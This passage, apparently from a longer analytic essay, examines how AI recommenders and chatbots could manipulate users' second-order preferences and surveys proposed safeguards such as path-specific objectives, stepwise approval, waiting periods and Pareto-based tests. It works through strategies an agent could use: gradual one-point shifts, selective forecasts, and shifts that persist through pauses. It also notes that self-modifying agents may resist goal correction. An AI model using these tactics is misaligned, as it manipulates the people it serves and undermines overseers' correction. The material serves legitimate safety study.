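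The same calculation works in the five-step example if P is the delicate part. The agent calculates what it would earn by shifting P to Q while assuming that the person will still hold P afterwards. On that assumption, the change from A to B remains forbidden, and the plan earns 4, which is less than the agent would earn by doing nothing.

The calculation needs an assumption about how the delicate part would develop by itself. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three options: simulate its development under a trusted default policy, use a rule for how such things usually develop, or assume that nothing will change. They note that a designer generally can't establish these effects by experiment over more than one step, and has to rely on a simulation or further assumptions.

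The agent may still change people by accident and then take advantage of the change. In the ice cream example, an agent that acts at random 10 percent of the time sometimes knocks the person into the river, then takes the short path because the person is out of the way. Farquhar and colleagues regard this as sensible adaptation in many cases. It is more worrying when the delicate part is someone's second-order preferences. A recommender might weaken P by being enjoyable, find that the person now holds Q, and then change A to B with their approval. This isn't endorsement manipulation, because the recommender never had a reason to seek that approval, but the person loses the same preferences.

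The method is therefore safe only if the delicate part is also "stable", Farquhar and colleagues' term for something that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm. They compare this to a puzzle box that opens if someone presses the right spots but survives being used as a mallet. In their simulated recommender, users' tastes were not stable. Path-specific objectives slowed the drift without much loss of accuracy, but even random recommendations caused some drift, because users grew more interested in whatever they saw.

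Second-order preferences may suit this method better than tastes do. Ashton and Franklin think these preferences are steadier in everyday life, which amounts to calling them stable in this sense, though an agent may still be able to shift them on purpose. If so, removing the agent's aim of shifting them would remove most of the danger. But Farquhar and colleagues tested only tastes, and they consider stability a matter of degree that designers have to establish case by case.

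A path-specific objective allows welcome changes but gives the agent no credit for them. The woman's chatbot might incidentally ease her contempt for rest, but it would never choose a reply to do so, even though she came for that help.

### Short horizons

A designer could also limit how far ahead the agent plans, so that it gains nothing from manipulating people. In the original five-step example, manipulation benefits the agent only if it plans at least four steps ahead, so a three-step limit removes the incentive. This limit requires no baseline and no information about second-order preferences.

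A horizon of one doesn't prevent the shift when the shift itself is rewarded immediately. Suppose the agent shifts P by joking about people who worry over their attention span, and the jokes are funny enough that this step earns 2 instead of 0. An agent with a horizon of one would make the shift, since doing nothing earns only 1. It wouldn't then change A to B, because that step earns nothing, but the person would be ready to approve the change if the next system they used made it.

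Derek is no safer, because his ambition makes the first step towards poetry immediately attractive. Carroll and colleagues find that optimizing over a horizon of one step still pushes him into poetry.

Different harms may also call for different horizons. A longer horizon removes the incentive for clickbait, but Carroll and colleagues point out that it may create one to encourage addiction, which increases reward only after many steps. The system may also not act on the horizon its designer sets, since repeated retraining can make a short-sighted recommender behave as if it plans ahead.

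Short horizons also rule out help that takes time. Because Diana's numbers are the same as Bob's, a two-step horizon that stops the recommender from converting Bob also stops the trainer from nudging Diana when she is tired.

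## Scoring each change by earlier second-order preferences

A designer can let people's second-order preferences change and still restrict how the agent changes them. Under step-by-step scoring, the agent may shift a person's second-order preferences only if the person would approve of the shift based on the second-order preferences they held just before it. The new preferences then become the standard for whatever the agent proposes next.

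In the five-step example, P would now rule out the change from A to B and also be the standard for judging any proposal to replace P with Q. Someone who holds P will refuse that proposal if they see where it leads, because a person who no longer cares about their attention span won't protect it. The agent's best remaining option is to leave them alone and earn 5.

The refusal follows from P itself, so it doesn't require a separate third-order preference. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) formalises a similar argument that the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro made about machines. He argued that any sufficiently intelligent system will try to keep its goals, because its future versions are more likely to achieve those goals if they still have them.

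Step-by-step scoring also allows changes that freezing would block. A chatbot could help the woman who despises herself for enjoying rest, though an influence ban would forbid that help. As soon as she held a kinder standard, it would be used to score later changes, whereas a frozen record would keep using her old one.

### Ten approved moves

The rule works in the five-step example because the agent has to get from P to Q in one jump. Suppose instead that second-order preferences about attention spans lie on a scale from 0 to 10. People at 0 guard their attention span fiercely, people at 10 think that doing so is snobbish, and only people at 10 would permit the change from A to B. At every position, people refuse a large move but approve a move of one point towards 10, perhaps because they would feel a little less guilty about an idle evening and would still rule out short clips.

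The agent can now propose one point at a time. Ten moves take ten steps and the change from A to B takes one more, so the agent earns 3(H − 11) over H steps. It earns H if it does nothing. Making the changes therefore earns more when 3(H − 11) > H, which holds for horizons of 17 steps or longer.

| Horizon (steps) | Ten moves, then change A to B | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 | 12 |
| 16 | 15 | 16 |
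| 17 | 18 | 17 |
| 50 | 117 | 50 |

Someone at position 0 would have refused to go to position 10 in one move, but the agent can take them there one step at a time without breaking the rule. The person can approve every step without approving the whole change, partly because small distances accumulate and partly because their preferences change along the way. At position 0 they approve only the first move, and the last move needs their approval only at position 9, when they object to position 10 much less. The result meets all three conditions for endorsement manipulation, even though the person consented to every shift.

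If people are more cautious, this only takes longer. When they accept changes of half a point at a time, the agent needs twenty moves and gains if the horizon is 32 or longer.

However, a single firm refusal along the way would stop the agent. If a person at each position independently had a 90 percent chance of approving the next move, the agent could lead only about 35 percent of people all the way. But over fifty steps, the agent would still do best to try with everyone, since it would gain 67 points if it succeeded and lose at most ten if it failed.

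### Gandhi and the murder pills

The blogger Scott Alexander describes a slide of this kind in *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012). Someone offers Gandhi $1 million to take a pill that would turn him into an unstoppable murderer. He refuses, because he doesn't want anyone to die. Then he gets the same offer for a pill that would make him only 1 percent less reluctant to murder. That seems a good deal, since he would still be a pacifist and could give the money to charity.

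Gandhi might sensibly plan to take five of these pills and stop. But the man who decides about the sixth is only 95 percent Gandhi and cares a little less about pacifism. If each successive Gandhi is willing to become 5 percent more murderous, but no more, he will keep taking pills until he is killing people. Refusing the first pill would prevent this, but Alexander finds that odd too, because it means turning down a million dollars to avoid an almost imperceptible change.

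His solution is a "Schelling fence", an arbitrary boundary that the person commits to in advance. Gandhi could swear to stop at five pills, or give his most valuable possessions to a friend who will destroy them if he takes a sixth. The friend is important because 95 percent Gandhi would like to move the fence to 90 percent. An AI system that holds the boundary for someone would also need to refuse their later requests to move it.

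People can slide like this without any change in their values. In Alexander's other example, he is playing a computer game at midnight and has work in the morning. Ten more minutes of play always seem worth more than ten minutes of sleep, so he plays until sunrise, though he would never have agreed to that at the start of the evening. An agent could therefore get someone whose values stayed the same to approve a series of small steps by always asking about one step at a time.

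A person might keep sliding even if, unlike Gandhi, he isn't bribed. Stuart Armstrong, who also led the research on the envelope example, describes such a slide in a 2013 post, *Mahatma Armstrong: CEVed to death*. He imagines wanting to be more altruistic and becoming so. His second self extends his concern to animals, and later selves extend it to all living things and then, since the border of life is unclear, to everything of worth. The sixth values everything, including rocks. The seventh is so troubled by animals that eat each other and damage valuable rocks that he decides to destroy all life. Some readers thought the reasoning too sloppy for an intelligent person to follow. They were right, but a system pursuing a particular outcome could supply better reasons.

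The post criticises coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal that AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and were more the people they wished to be. In the comments, readers disagreed about which of the seven selves should have stopped. One said the mistake was the first change, and another said it was the last.

### Agents that judge changes to their own goals

Everitt and colleagues study machines that can rewrite their own goals, so the machine is in the same position as Gandhi or the person on the ten-point scale. They compare three ways in which such a machine might evaluate its future:

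- A **hedonistic** agent scores each future moment by the goal it will have then. Its best plan is to adopt a goal that gives everything full marks. In their example, a chess program finds a bug that lets it replace its goal in this way, and afterwards has no reason to play well.
- An **ignorant** agent scores the future by its present goal, but predicts its later actions as though its present self would still be choosing them. It sees no difference between altering itself and not doing so, and may ruin itself by accident.
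- A **realistic** agent also scores the future by its present goal, but takes into account that the altered self will make the later choices.

They prove that a realistic agent makes only harmless changes. Let h be everything that has happened before step t, π₁ the policy the agent started with, and π_t the policy it has at step t. Let Q₁ be the total future value of an action, judged by the agent's initial goal. If the initial policy is the best one by that measure, then on the path the agent actually follows,

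Q₁(h, π_t(h)) = Q₁(h, π₁(h))

No matter how many times the agent has rewritten itself, its next action serves its original goal as well as the action the original agent would have chosen. The theorem doesn't require a penalty for self-modification, so the agent can still make useful changes, such as computing the same decisions faster.

Someone who approves one point at a time resembles the ignorant agent. They use their own standard, but they assume their present self will decide about the next point, when their changed self will. A realistic person at position 0 would judge the first move by everything it leads to.

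That need not mean refusing the first move. Suppose everyone on the ten-point scale foresees what every later self will do, and accepts ending up one point away but no further. Someone at position 9 refuses to move, because at position 10 they would permit the change to B. Someone at 8 can therefore move to 9 and be sure of stopping there. Someone at 7 refuses, since moving to 8 would lead to 9, two points away. The pattern alternates down the scale, so someone at 0 moves to 1 and stops. Gandhi could similarly take some pills safely if he knew which later self would refuse. But this result is fragile, because adding one point to the scale would make someone at 0 refuse to move.

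### Approval by every earlier standard

Armstrong concludes that he would want his initial values to dominate whenever they conflict greatly with his later ones. A similar rule would allow a shift only if the resulting position is acceptable by every standard the person has held so far. On the ten-point scale, the agent can move someone from 0 to 1. Position 2 is unacceptable by the standard they held at 0, so the agent can't move them any further and can't get them to 10, however long the horizon.

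Under this rule, any change the agent helps with must always satisfy the first standard, as with a frozen record, and every later standard too. Someone who starts at 5 and moves to 6 can go back to 5 but can never let the agent take them to 4, because 4 is more than one point from 6. The rule most restricts people who have changed a lot for other reasons. If friends gradually talk someone round from 0 to 5, no position is within one point of every standard they have held, so the agent may never again help them change. A reader of Armstrong's post objected to giving the first self a vote before it has gone through the arguments, since its values may have implications it hasn't noticed.

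Carroll and colleagues propose a stricter relative of this rule, which they call unambiguous desirability. A policy π passes only if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ in Θ

where EU_θ is the expected total reward as judged in cognitive state θ. The person must do at least as well as under inaction by the standards of every state they could reach, whether or not they ever reach it. Among the policies that pass, the designer then picks one that can't be improved for any state without making another worse off. In both Bob's case and Diana's, only inaction passes. Carroll and colleagues accept that the rule is conservative, and suggest that if nothing but inaction passes, the designer should consider whether to build the system.

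A softer version would limit how many moves separate a person from their starting point. One reader of Armstrong's post suggested two or three, enough for some growth but too few to reach horrifying values. The reader would also let the person raise the limit after changing. On the ten-point scale, that would make the limit ineffective, because someone at position 3 could approve a fourth move by approving a higher limit.

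### Approval of the whole path

A designer could instead ask people to approve everything a change will lead to, as the realistic agent does. The system would tell someone at position 0 that the proposed point is the first of ten and that they will end up preferring short clips. They would refuse. If their preferences later changed for other reasons, the old ones would have no special authority, unlike under a rule that gives their first standard a permanent veto.

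A drawback is that people may refuse good paths as well as bad ones. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic machine resists its designers' attempts to correct a mistaken goal, and that if learning would change its goal, it has an incentive to turn itself into a machine that doesn't learn. One of Armstrong's readers imagined a person behaving similarly, a white man in the eighteenth century who opposes rights for black people because the same reasons would lead to rights for women. He refuses the first change because he correctly predicts the second. Another reader compared the problem to children who learn that they will come to care more about work than play, and look for a way to avoid growing up.

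The woman who despises herself for enjoying rest may face this choice in a milder form. She wants the insults in her head to stop, but she is appalled by the idea of becoming someone who turns down a promotion to keep her weekends free. If the chatbot honestly predicts that outcome, she may refuse help that she would have been very glad of. She gets the help if the chatbot instead asks her to approve a little less self-contempt at a time, but then she has no more protection than someone on the ten-point scale. The small approvals don't distinguish her recovery from manipulation. Perhaps the difference is whether the chatbot chose the steps because of where they lead.

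Whole-path approval also depends on people judging the path well. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, reply to the 2016 theorem by dropping its assumption that the agent always picks the best action. Their agent can make choices that fall short of the best by up to ε in total value. It discounts later rewards by a factor γ, below 1, for each step. Each step is worth between 0 and 1, and by step t the agent may have changed so much that the value it can expect to lose from then on reaches

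min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ))

The loss can grow because discounting makes a disaster far in the future look small today. With γ at 0.9, the most the agent could expect is 10. An error of only 0.01 at the start could permit a path on which the agent is losing all 10 by step 67. This is a worst case and not a prediction, but it suggests how someone who cares somewhat less about the distant parts of a path, and judges slightly carelessly, might approve a whole path that ends somewhere terrible by their own original standard.

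Tětek and colleagues show that errors in the agent's beliefs, goal or discounting don't compound in this way if it always chooses the best action given what it believes. With the same discounting, if its predictions are off by at most one percentage point at each step, the agent loses no more than 1.65 of the possible 10, however long it runs. If they are off by ten points, the limit rises to about 9.5. Small honest errors in a forecast are therefore tolerable, but large ones may not be.

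The agent has a reason to make the forecast very inaccurate, since an honest one would lose it the 67 points it stands to gain over fifty steps. If the agent writes the forecast, it could lie, though a ban on increasing people's factual errors, like Kanwal and Tran's, covers lies. It could also tell the truth selectively, for instance by saying that people at position 10 no longer feel guilty about their evenings and mentioning only in passing that they watch clips all night.

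The easiest bias to overlook comes from ending the forecast too soon. The agent could describe each one-point move accurately but leave out that it will ask again tomorrow. The person would then be back to approving single steps. A forecast therefore has to include the agent's own future requests, which the agent knows more about than anyone else.

A designer could have the forecast written by a separate system that gains nothing from the person's choice. It would also help to make the permission binding, so that approving a path to position 1 does not approve any later path. But a later self will then want to approve a new path, and the designer has to decide whose approval counts. If the new self can approve it alone, the slide can continue even with honest forecasts whenever people fail to look beyond the next path. If the old self must also agree, the first standard can again block the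 change.

### Slower change and time away from the agent

Limiting the rate of change keeps the current standard in use and gives people more time to notice where they are heading. Suppose each step is a day and the agent may move someone by at most one point every 30 days. It makes its tenth move on day 271 and changes A to B on day 272. While it waits, it earns 1 a day, the same as if it left the person alone. It earns nothing on only 11 days, and six days with B more than make up for those, so the agent gains from the manipulation if the horizon is at least 278 days.

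A limit of one point every 40 days would deter an agent that plans a year ahead, but not one that plans for 368 days. It would also hold back people who are ready to change faster, such as a woman who could lose her contempt in a month of good conversations but would have to take a year. If the limit covers change from every cause, the chatbot might have to slow down a change that began with a friend. If it covers only the chatbot's influence, someone has to work out which part of the change the chatbot caused.

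Unlike a speed limit, a waiting period requires the agent to withdraw for a while after each shift, and the person decides about the next move only when the period ends. During that time, their preferences develop as they would under the inaction policy, but starting from where the agent left them.

Pauses work well against shifts that fade without constant reinforcement. If people always drift back a point during the pause, the agent never gets them past position 1. If they drift back only half the time, it needs about nineteen moves on average instead of ten, provided that it can change A to B as soon as they reach position 10. If they don't drift back at all, the pause only slows the agent down, because people still hold the standard it gave them and will approve the next point.

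The agent would then gain from making shifts that last while it is absent. It could introduce the person to an online group that laughs at worries about attention spans, and the group would keep influencing the person during every pause. A designer who compared the person's views before and after a pause might see them hold steady, or even move further towards 10, and take this as a sign that the change was the person's own.

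Someone who is really growing may need continued support instead of a pause. Early in treatment, the woman's new attitude to rest may last only while somebody keeps encouraging it, and a month alone with her old habits could undo a change she wanted. Letting her choose when to pause would avoid this, but if the agent had made her dependent on it, she might never choose to.

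## Requiring approval both before and after the change

If an agent needs someone's approval at only one moment, it can influence them beforehand so that they approve. A designer might therefore count a change as endorsed only if the person approves both before and after it. Philosophers and economists came to this rule while arguing about nudges, which are small changes in how a choice is presented that steer people without removing any options. Putting the salad at the front of a cafeteria is an example.

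### Asking only afterwards

In their 2008 book *Nudge*, the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein wrote that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves". Pettigrew (2023), in *Nudging for changing selves*, takes this to mean that a nudge is legitimate if the person would approve of it afterwards under ideal conditions, with all the relevant evidence, unlimited time and no irrational habits of thought. The nudger has to work out whether the person would approve, because nobody actually asks them. He adds that the person should be glad somebody nudged them, not just glad of their choice. Someone who wants to make their own mistakes might like the result and still object to the nudge.

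Many cases are easy to judge. *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (Sunstein, 2017) describes Luke, who forgets his heart medication until his doctor starts texting him reminders, and Ted, a smoker who quits after seeing graphic pictures on cigarette packets. Luke wanted to take his pills all along, and Ted already wished he had never started smoking.

Sunstein concedes that in other cases the nudge produces the later preference. If Mary's default health plan is cheap and basic, she keeps it and prefers it. If the default is instead expensive and comprehensive, she prefers that one. She will say she is better off whichever plan she gets, so her answer can't be used to choose the default. Sunstein thinks the choice then requires some direct judgement about her welfare. He still finds the test useful because it rules out nudges that people end up disliking. But he admits that this may not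 be entirely comforting when the nudger has altered their preferences, and he recalls the end of *1984*, where Orwell's hero comes to love Big Brother.

The test rules out very little endorsement manipulation. An employer who moves the salad has to accept whatever the staff then think of the change, but the agent in the five-step example can keep influencing people until they approve.

The economist Robert Sugden argues that Thaler and Sunstein switch between two readings of their test, and that their book would have been less persuasive if they had kept to one. The first reading covers people like Ted, who admit that they lack self-control, and Sugden thinks such people are rare. The second asks what people would choose if they made no errors, which he considers plainly paternalistic. Sunstein replies that he and Thaler openly accept a mild paternalism about means. He also reports that in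 his online survey of about 200 people, 70 percent said they had some problem with self-control.

Sugden's answer to this reply matters more for AI systems. According to *Sugden v. Sunstein on Nudging, Round 3* (2019), a blog post outlining his answer, he thinks the key issue is whether people's preferences depend on their context, not whether someone asks them before or after. If preferences depend on context, they can't settle which context to put people in. By the same reasoning, a person's approval under Q can't settle whether the agent should have moved them from P to Q.

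People's satisfaction with a nudge may also hide the nudger's mistake. *Agentic preferences* (Fabian and Dold, 2022) discusses a proposal that cafeterias use smaller plates to correct a visual illusion that makes people take too much food. Its proponents argued that customers were just as satisfied with the smaller plates. But plate size also signals how much it is normal to eat, so small plates may create a bias instead of correcting one, and customers could be satisfied in either case. Fabian and Dold would rely instead on fairly stable preferences that people develop by trying things and noticing how they feel. That seems sensible for cafeterias, but less helpful when an AI system supplies much of the experience people learn from.

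### Being glad afterwards

The test has particular trouble with what L. A. Paul calls transformative experiences, some of which change a person's values. Pettigrew credits a 2019 paper by Paul and Sunstein with raising this problem, although Fabian and Dold read the same paper as a defence of approval after the fact. In *As Judged by Themselves* (2025), Paul and Sunstein conclude that the test gives no unique answer for such experiences, because people might be happy whichever way they choose. They think comparing welfare directly might give an answer, despite serious doubts about whether such different lives can be compared.

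Pettigrew's main example is Happy Parent. Someone without children slightly prefers to stay that way, since it leaves them time for friends and volunteering. They also know that if they adopted a child, they would come to love it and vastly prefer being a parent. Suppose the government nudges them into adopting. Afterwards they are delighted, so the nudge passes the test. Yet the government has steered them towards something they didn't want, knowing that they would want it once they had it.

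The philosopher Elizabeth Harman examines the same reasoning in the first person in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* (2009). It can be good reasoning, as when someone comfortable on the sofa goes for a run because they will be glad they did. Pettigrew adapts one of Harman's cases to show how it can go wrong. Deborah wants a baby but has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty, and if she waits three months there will be no risk. She knows that if she conceives now, she will love that child and would not swap them for the healthy one she could have had. She would be glad she had conceived now, but that is a bad reason not to wait.

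Bob's approval of his conversion is worse evidence than Deborah's gladness. Nobody chose Deborah's pregnancy because of how she would later feel about it, but a system scored by Bob's final judgment would convert him because he would be glad afterward.

### Adding a question beforehand

The natural fix is to require approval both before and after the change. Before the adoption, the happy parent would have refused, and so would Deborah if someone had tried to nudge her into conceiving right away. Pettigrew considers the worry that some nudges stop working when people know about them, but the test depends only on what people would say, so the nudger never has to tell them.

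In the five-step example, the repair's success depends on when the person is first asked for approval. If the person is asked just before the change from A to B, the agent can shift P to Q first and still earn 9. If the person is asked before the agent has done anything, they still hold P and refuse. The first question therefore has to come before the agent's first contact with the person, so the rule relies on a fixed answer that gets older with every year of use.

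Also requiring approval after the change helps people who welcome a change in advance and regret it later. For example, it would stop Derek's assistant from pushing him into poetry, as long as the designer can predict that he will come to hate life as a poet.

An agent can also manipulate the answer to the second question. Suppose someone has no objection to short clips at the start but would later come to regret the new taste. The agent could change A to B in the first step, earn 3 in each of the next three, and spend the last step talking them out of their regret. It would earn 9, compared with 5 for leaving them alone. The two questions together therefore protect people who object at the outset, but anyone who says yes at the start is protected only by the second question.

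### Approving twice and still losing out

Sincere approval both before and after a change may not be enough. In Pettigrew's Unhappy Parent case, someone without children values that life highly and the life of a parent slightly more. If they adopt, they will still prefer being a parent, but they will think little of that life and even less of the childless life they gave up.

| | Value given to life without children | Value given to life as a parent |
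|---|---|---|
| Happy Parent, before | 12 | 8 |
| Happy Parent, after adopting | 4 | 128 |
| Unhappy Parent, before | 120 | 128 |
| Unhappy Parent, after adopting | 8 | 12 |

In both cases, someone who doesn't adopt keeps their earlier values. The unhappy parent ranks parenthood first both before and after adopting, so a nudge towards adoption passes the repaired test. But they end up with a life they value at 12, when they could have had one they valued at 120 with only slight regret.

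A companion chatbot could do the same to its users. Someone might look forward to having one, then lose touch with friends until life with the chatbot seems poor but still better than life without it. They would approve of having the chatbot both before and after, so asking twice would not catch the problem. This isn't endorsement manipulation, since the chatbot needn't have shifted any second-order preference.

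Pettigrew's solution is to change the two questions. He calls the value someone places on a life at a given time their local utility. He argues that people make decisions on behalf of all their past, present and future selves, and should use a weighted average of those selves' local utilities, which he calls their global utility. The average for each possible life covers the selves who would exist in that life.

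Suppose the person gives their present self three times as much weight as their future self. For the happy parent, adopting is then worth

¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38

and not adopting is worth 12, because both selves in that life value it at 12. For the unhappy parent, adopting is worth ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99 and not adopting is worth 120. Pettigrew's test allows a nudge if it leads to the better option by the person's global utilities both before and after. It therefore forbids the nudge in Unhappy Parent, as he wanted.

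It also allows the nudge in Happy Parent, the case that made the original test look wrong. Pettigrew accepts this result. The happy parent's future self is so enthusiastic that, with his numbers, it needs only a little over 3 percent of the weight for adoption to come out ahead. He thinks people normally have to give each of their selves at least some weight, so it would be hard for someone to keep a sufficiently pleased future self from deciding the outcome.

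### Shifting the weights

The weights could explain why many people side with energised Diana but not with influenced Bob, even though their scores are identical. Suppose each score is the value one self gives to a whole life. If natural Bob gives his influenced self a weight of w, becoming a conspiracy theorist is worth −100(1 − w) + 100w to him, and staying as he is is worth 10. Becoming one is therefore better only if w is above 55 percent. Bob may well give that self far less weight, and Pettigrew allows people to give none at all to a self whose values they find morally abhorrent. Diana may identify strongly with the person who enjoys exercise and give her 60 percent.

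But these weights are attitudes towards one's own possible preferences, so an agent that can shift second-order preferences can probably shift the weights too. Suppose Bob gives his influenced self a quarter of the weight, which makes conversion worth −50. The recommender could show him videos about how people always underestimate their future selves and how narrow-minded it is to dismiss the person one might become. The videos need not mention conspiracy theories. Once Bob gives his influenced self more than 55 percent of the weight, he approves of being converted.

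The recommender could also leave the weights alone and make influenced Bob more enthusiastic. At a weight of one quarter, conversion comes out ahead if influenced Bob values it at more than 340 instead of 100. A system that could produce fanatics would therefore get permission more easily than one that could produce only mild believers. Asking Bob again afterwards offers little protection, because by then he probably gives most of the weight to his influenced self. If that weight is three quarters, conversion is worth 50 to him even if his influenced self values it at only 100.

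Pettigrew expects the weights to change over time, and gives this as the reason for asking people both before and after the change. He doesn't think they also have to consider how their other selves would set the weights, just as someone choosing for a group needn't consider how each member would have weighed the others. This is reasonable for someone making their own decision, but it doesn't protect them from an agent that changes the weights before they are first asked.

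Many people have never set such weights, for instance because they have never considered how much their retired self should matter to them now. Pettigrew would then allow a nudge only on strong evidence that they would have set the weights in a way that favours it. He objects to other nudges because they would let a government, or any other actor with great power over people's lives, shape what those people want, as party propaganda in schools would. His objection isn't about autonomy, since the person may well endorse the outcome on reflection. A company whose assistant people consult about everything might count as an actor with that kind of power.

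The ideal conditions are also open to influence. Suppose someone pays £140 a month into a pension and refuses to pay £200 because they care very little about their retired self. Whether they would approve of a nudge towards £200 depends on whether that indifference counts as irrational under the ideal conditions. Pettigrew would nearly always use the person's own view of rationality, which avoids imposing the government's view. But an agent might find it easier to change someone's view of rationality than their feelings about short clips.

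Carroll and colleagues think Pettigrew's approach makes significant progress, but they have two doubts about the weights. Resetting the weights at every step of a long interaction could lead to inconsistent plans, even if the weights are reasonable. They also find it unclear how to separate the weights from the values. Natural Bob's −100 may already include how much he cares about one day being a happy conspiracy theorist, in which case a separate weight would count that concern twice.

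### Approval from every self the person could become

Carroll and colleagues call a policy unambiguously desirable if the person would not rate it below inaction in any cognitive state they could reach. This condition needs no weights. Carroll and colleagues describe it as a generalisation of Pettigrew's heuristic to AI policies that act over many steps. They took the idea from game theory, where a deal is "individually rational" if no party would do better by walking away, and they treat the different people someone could become as the parties.

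In Bob's case, consider any policy that exposes him to conspiracy theories in n of H steps and does nothing in the others. The totals are:

| Who evaluates | The policy | Inaction |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10H − 110n | 10H |
| Influenced Bob | −100H + 200n | −100H |

Influenced Bob prefers every such policy to inaction, but natural Bob rejects any with n above zero. The same holds if the recommender acts at random, with n as the average number of exposures. Only inaction meets the requirement for approval both before and after the change, however long the horizon.

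Influenced Bob's approval can't make up for natural Bob's objection, even if influenced Bob values exposure at a million, because the test has to be met separately in each state. The designer also doesn't need to assume that the two Bobs' scores lie on a common scale, since the test only compares scores from the same Bob.

The agent also cannot choose a good moment to ask. The designer calculates in advance how the person would judge the plan in every state they could reach, so if they object to replacing P with Q while they hold P, that objection still counts after the change. This works only if the person's reward function reflects their objection to losing P, and a reward function in a DR-MDP may not. If it doesn't, someone who enjoys each of the agent's jokes about attention spans but would hate what the jokes do to them would not count as objecting.

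The parent cases show how much this test differs from Pettigrew's. In the table, adoption is the only alternative to inaction, and the later self gets a quarter of the weight before the change and three quarters after it.

| Case | Approval afterwards only | Approval before and after | Pettigrew's test | Unambiguous desirability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy Parent | Allows | Forbids | Allows | Forbids |
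| Unhappy Parent | Allows | Allows | Forbids | Allows |
| Bob | Allows | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids |

Unambiguous desirability gives the same results as the simple repair, including the wrong one for the unhappy parent. Carroll and colleagues' example of Charlie, who drinks too little water, has a similar problem. Making him anxious about dehydration passes their test, since even anxious Charlie would rather drink two units than one. The comparison leaves out that he is now more worried and less satisfied. They rate this outcome as hard to assess.

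The test can also allow influence that seems clearly good. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. After taking up either career, Taylor would prefer it to the other, but Taylor ranks staying stuck as worst both before and after the change. The test therefore permits an AI system to encourage either career, and a system whose owner sells cookery courses could encourage cooking to make the owner money.

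### Compensating the self who objects

Carroll and colleagues' full objective, ParetoUD, also requires the chosen policy to be Pareto efficient. This means that no other policy that meets the first requirement is better for one state without being worse for another.

Because the test adds up each self's rewards over the whole interaction, an agent can make up for a harmful change with something useful. Suppose Bob's recommender can also show him local news, which both Bobs value at 80 a step and which leaves him in his natural state. Over three steps, the totals are:

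| Plan | Natural Bob | Influenced Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Inaction | 30 | −300 |
| Local news three times | 240 | 240 |
| Local news twice, then conspiracy theories | 60 | 260 |

The last plan turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and it still passes because natural Bob gets more from the package than from inaction. It is also Pareto efficient, since influenced Bob slightly prefers it to three steps of news. If only natural Bob counted, three steps of news would rule it out. So a manipulated self can't get a policy past the first requirement by itself, but it can keep a better policy from ruling out a bad one under the second. Carroll and colleagues note that, in general, adding a state makes the first requirement stricter and the second looser. They leave open how to choose among efficient policies, but suggest methods for dividing the gains fairly between selves.

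Many free services similarly combine a useful product with some influence that people would refuse if they could refuse it separately. A designer could require every influence to pass on its own, without the news to make up for it. Natural Bob would then block the last step. But this requirement would also block some bargains people would gladly make, such as sitting through several tedious weeks of drills to learn a language.

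### Vetoes from selves nobody should become

The rule that stops influenced Bob from approving his own conversion also gives a veto to every other version of a person that the AI could bring about. Suppose a chatbot could help the woman who despises herself for enjoying rest. She values this help at 5 now and would value it at 8 after recovering, compared with 0 for doing nothing. But the chatbot could also convince her that self-contempt is the secret of her success. She would then value the help at −1, so the test forbids the chatbot from helping her.

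That state counts as reachable even if the chatbot is never meant to take her there, because the test includes any state that some policy open to the system could produce, even a policy no designer would use. A less persuasive chatbot that could not harden her contempt would be allowed to help her. As systems become better at changing people, they can produce more of these objectors, so the test leaves them fewer ways of doing good. Consulting ideal selves that nobody could reach, such as a perfectly wise version of the woman, would not help, because it would only add another possible veto.

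A designer could ignore the hardened self's veto on the grounds that only manipulation would produce her. The woman could then have her help, but Diana still couldn't have her nudges, because the self who objects to them is tired, not manipulated. And a company that wanted to convert Bob could claim that a manipulative press had caused his aversion to conspiracy theories, and ask the designer to ignore natural Bob's veto.

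## What makes an endorsement count

A rule that ignores a veto because manipulation produced it is justified only if a preference's origin affects how much it counts. But every preference has causes. Natural Bob may owe his aversion to conspiracy theories to his parents and a good history teacher, and he still has the right to refuse conversion. If manufactured approval lacks authority, the reason can't simply be that something caused it.

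A person's approval of a change is evidence that it suits them only if they would have withheld approval from a change that didn't. Similarly, a thermometer reading is evidence of a room's temperature when the air causes it, but not when a hand around the bulb does. The agent in the five-step example earns more under B, so it gets the person to approve of B whether or not B suits them. Their approval is therefore no evidence of whether B is good for them.

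Approval can also serve as permission. A surgeon may not operate on a patient who refuses, even if the operation would do the patient good. If an agent can manufacture permission, having to get it no longer restrains the agent. Philosophers have mostly studied the related question of what makes a desire someone's own. They wanted to know when people act freely and are responsible for what they do, so their answers only partly apply to permission.

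### Desires that people want to have

Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known answer in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, a 1971 essay that Watson (1982) reprints in *Free Will*. Frankfurt calls the desire that moves someone to act their "will". A second-order volition is a desire for a particular desire to be one's will. Not every second-order desire is a volition. A doctor who treats addicts might want to feel a craving for the drug, to understand his patients, without wanting the craving to move him to take it.

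Frankfurt compares three addicts with equally irresistible cravings. The unwilling addict wants his desire to abstain to win, so when he takes the drug, the craving moves him against his will. The "wanton" addict has no view about which of his desires should win. The willing addict is delighted with his addiction and would try to revive the craving if it faded. He couldn't stop if he tried, but Frankfurt thinks he takes the drug of his own free will, because the desire that moves him is the one he wants.

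The guilty viewer of trashy films is like the unwilling addict. Someone the agent has moved to B and Q is more like the willing addict, since they enjoy short clips and are content to enjoy them. On Frankfurt's account, the taste for clips is now their own.

### Why the higher desire should win

In *Free Agency* (1975), Watson asks what gives a second-order volition this authority. It is only another desire, so adding it to a conflict "is just to increase the number of contenders". A person could be indifferent to which of their second-order desires wins, just as the wanton addict is indifferent to which of his cravings wins. A third-order desire could decide between them, but its authority would need explaining too.

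Frankfurt anticipated the regress and thought a person could end it by identifying decisively with a desire. In his view, someone who wants without reservation to be moved by the desire to concentrate on his work can properly say that no question about his third-order desires arises. Watson found this arbitrary because it amounts to refusing to consider desires of a higher order.

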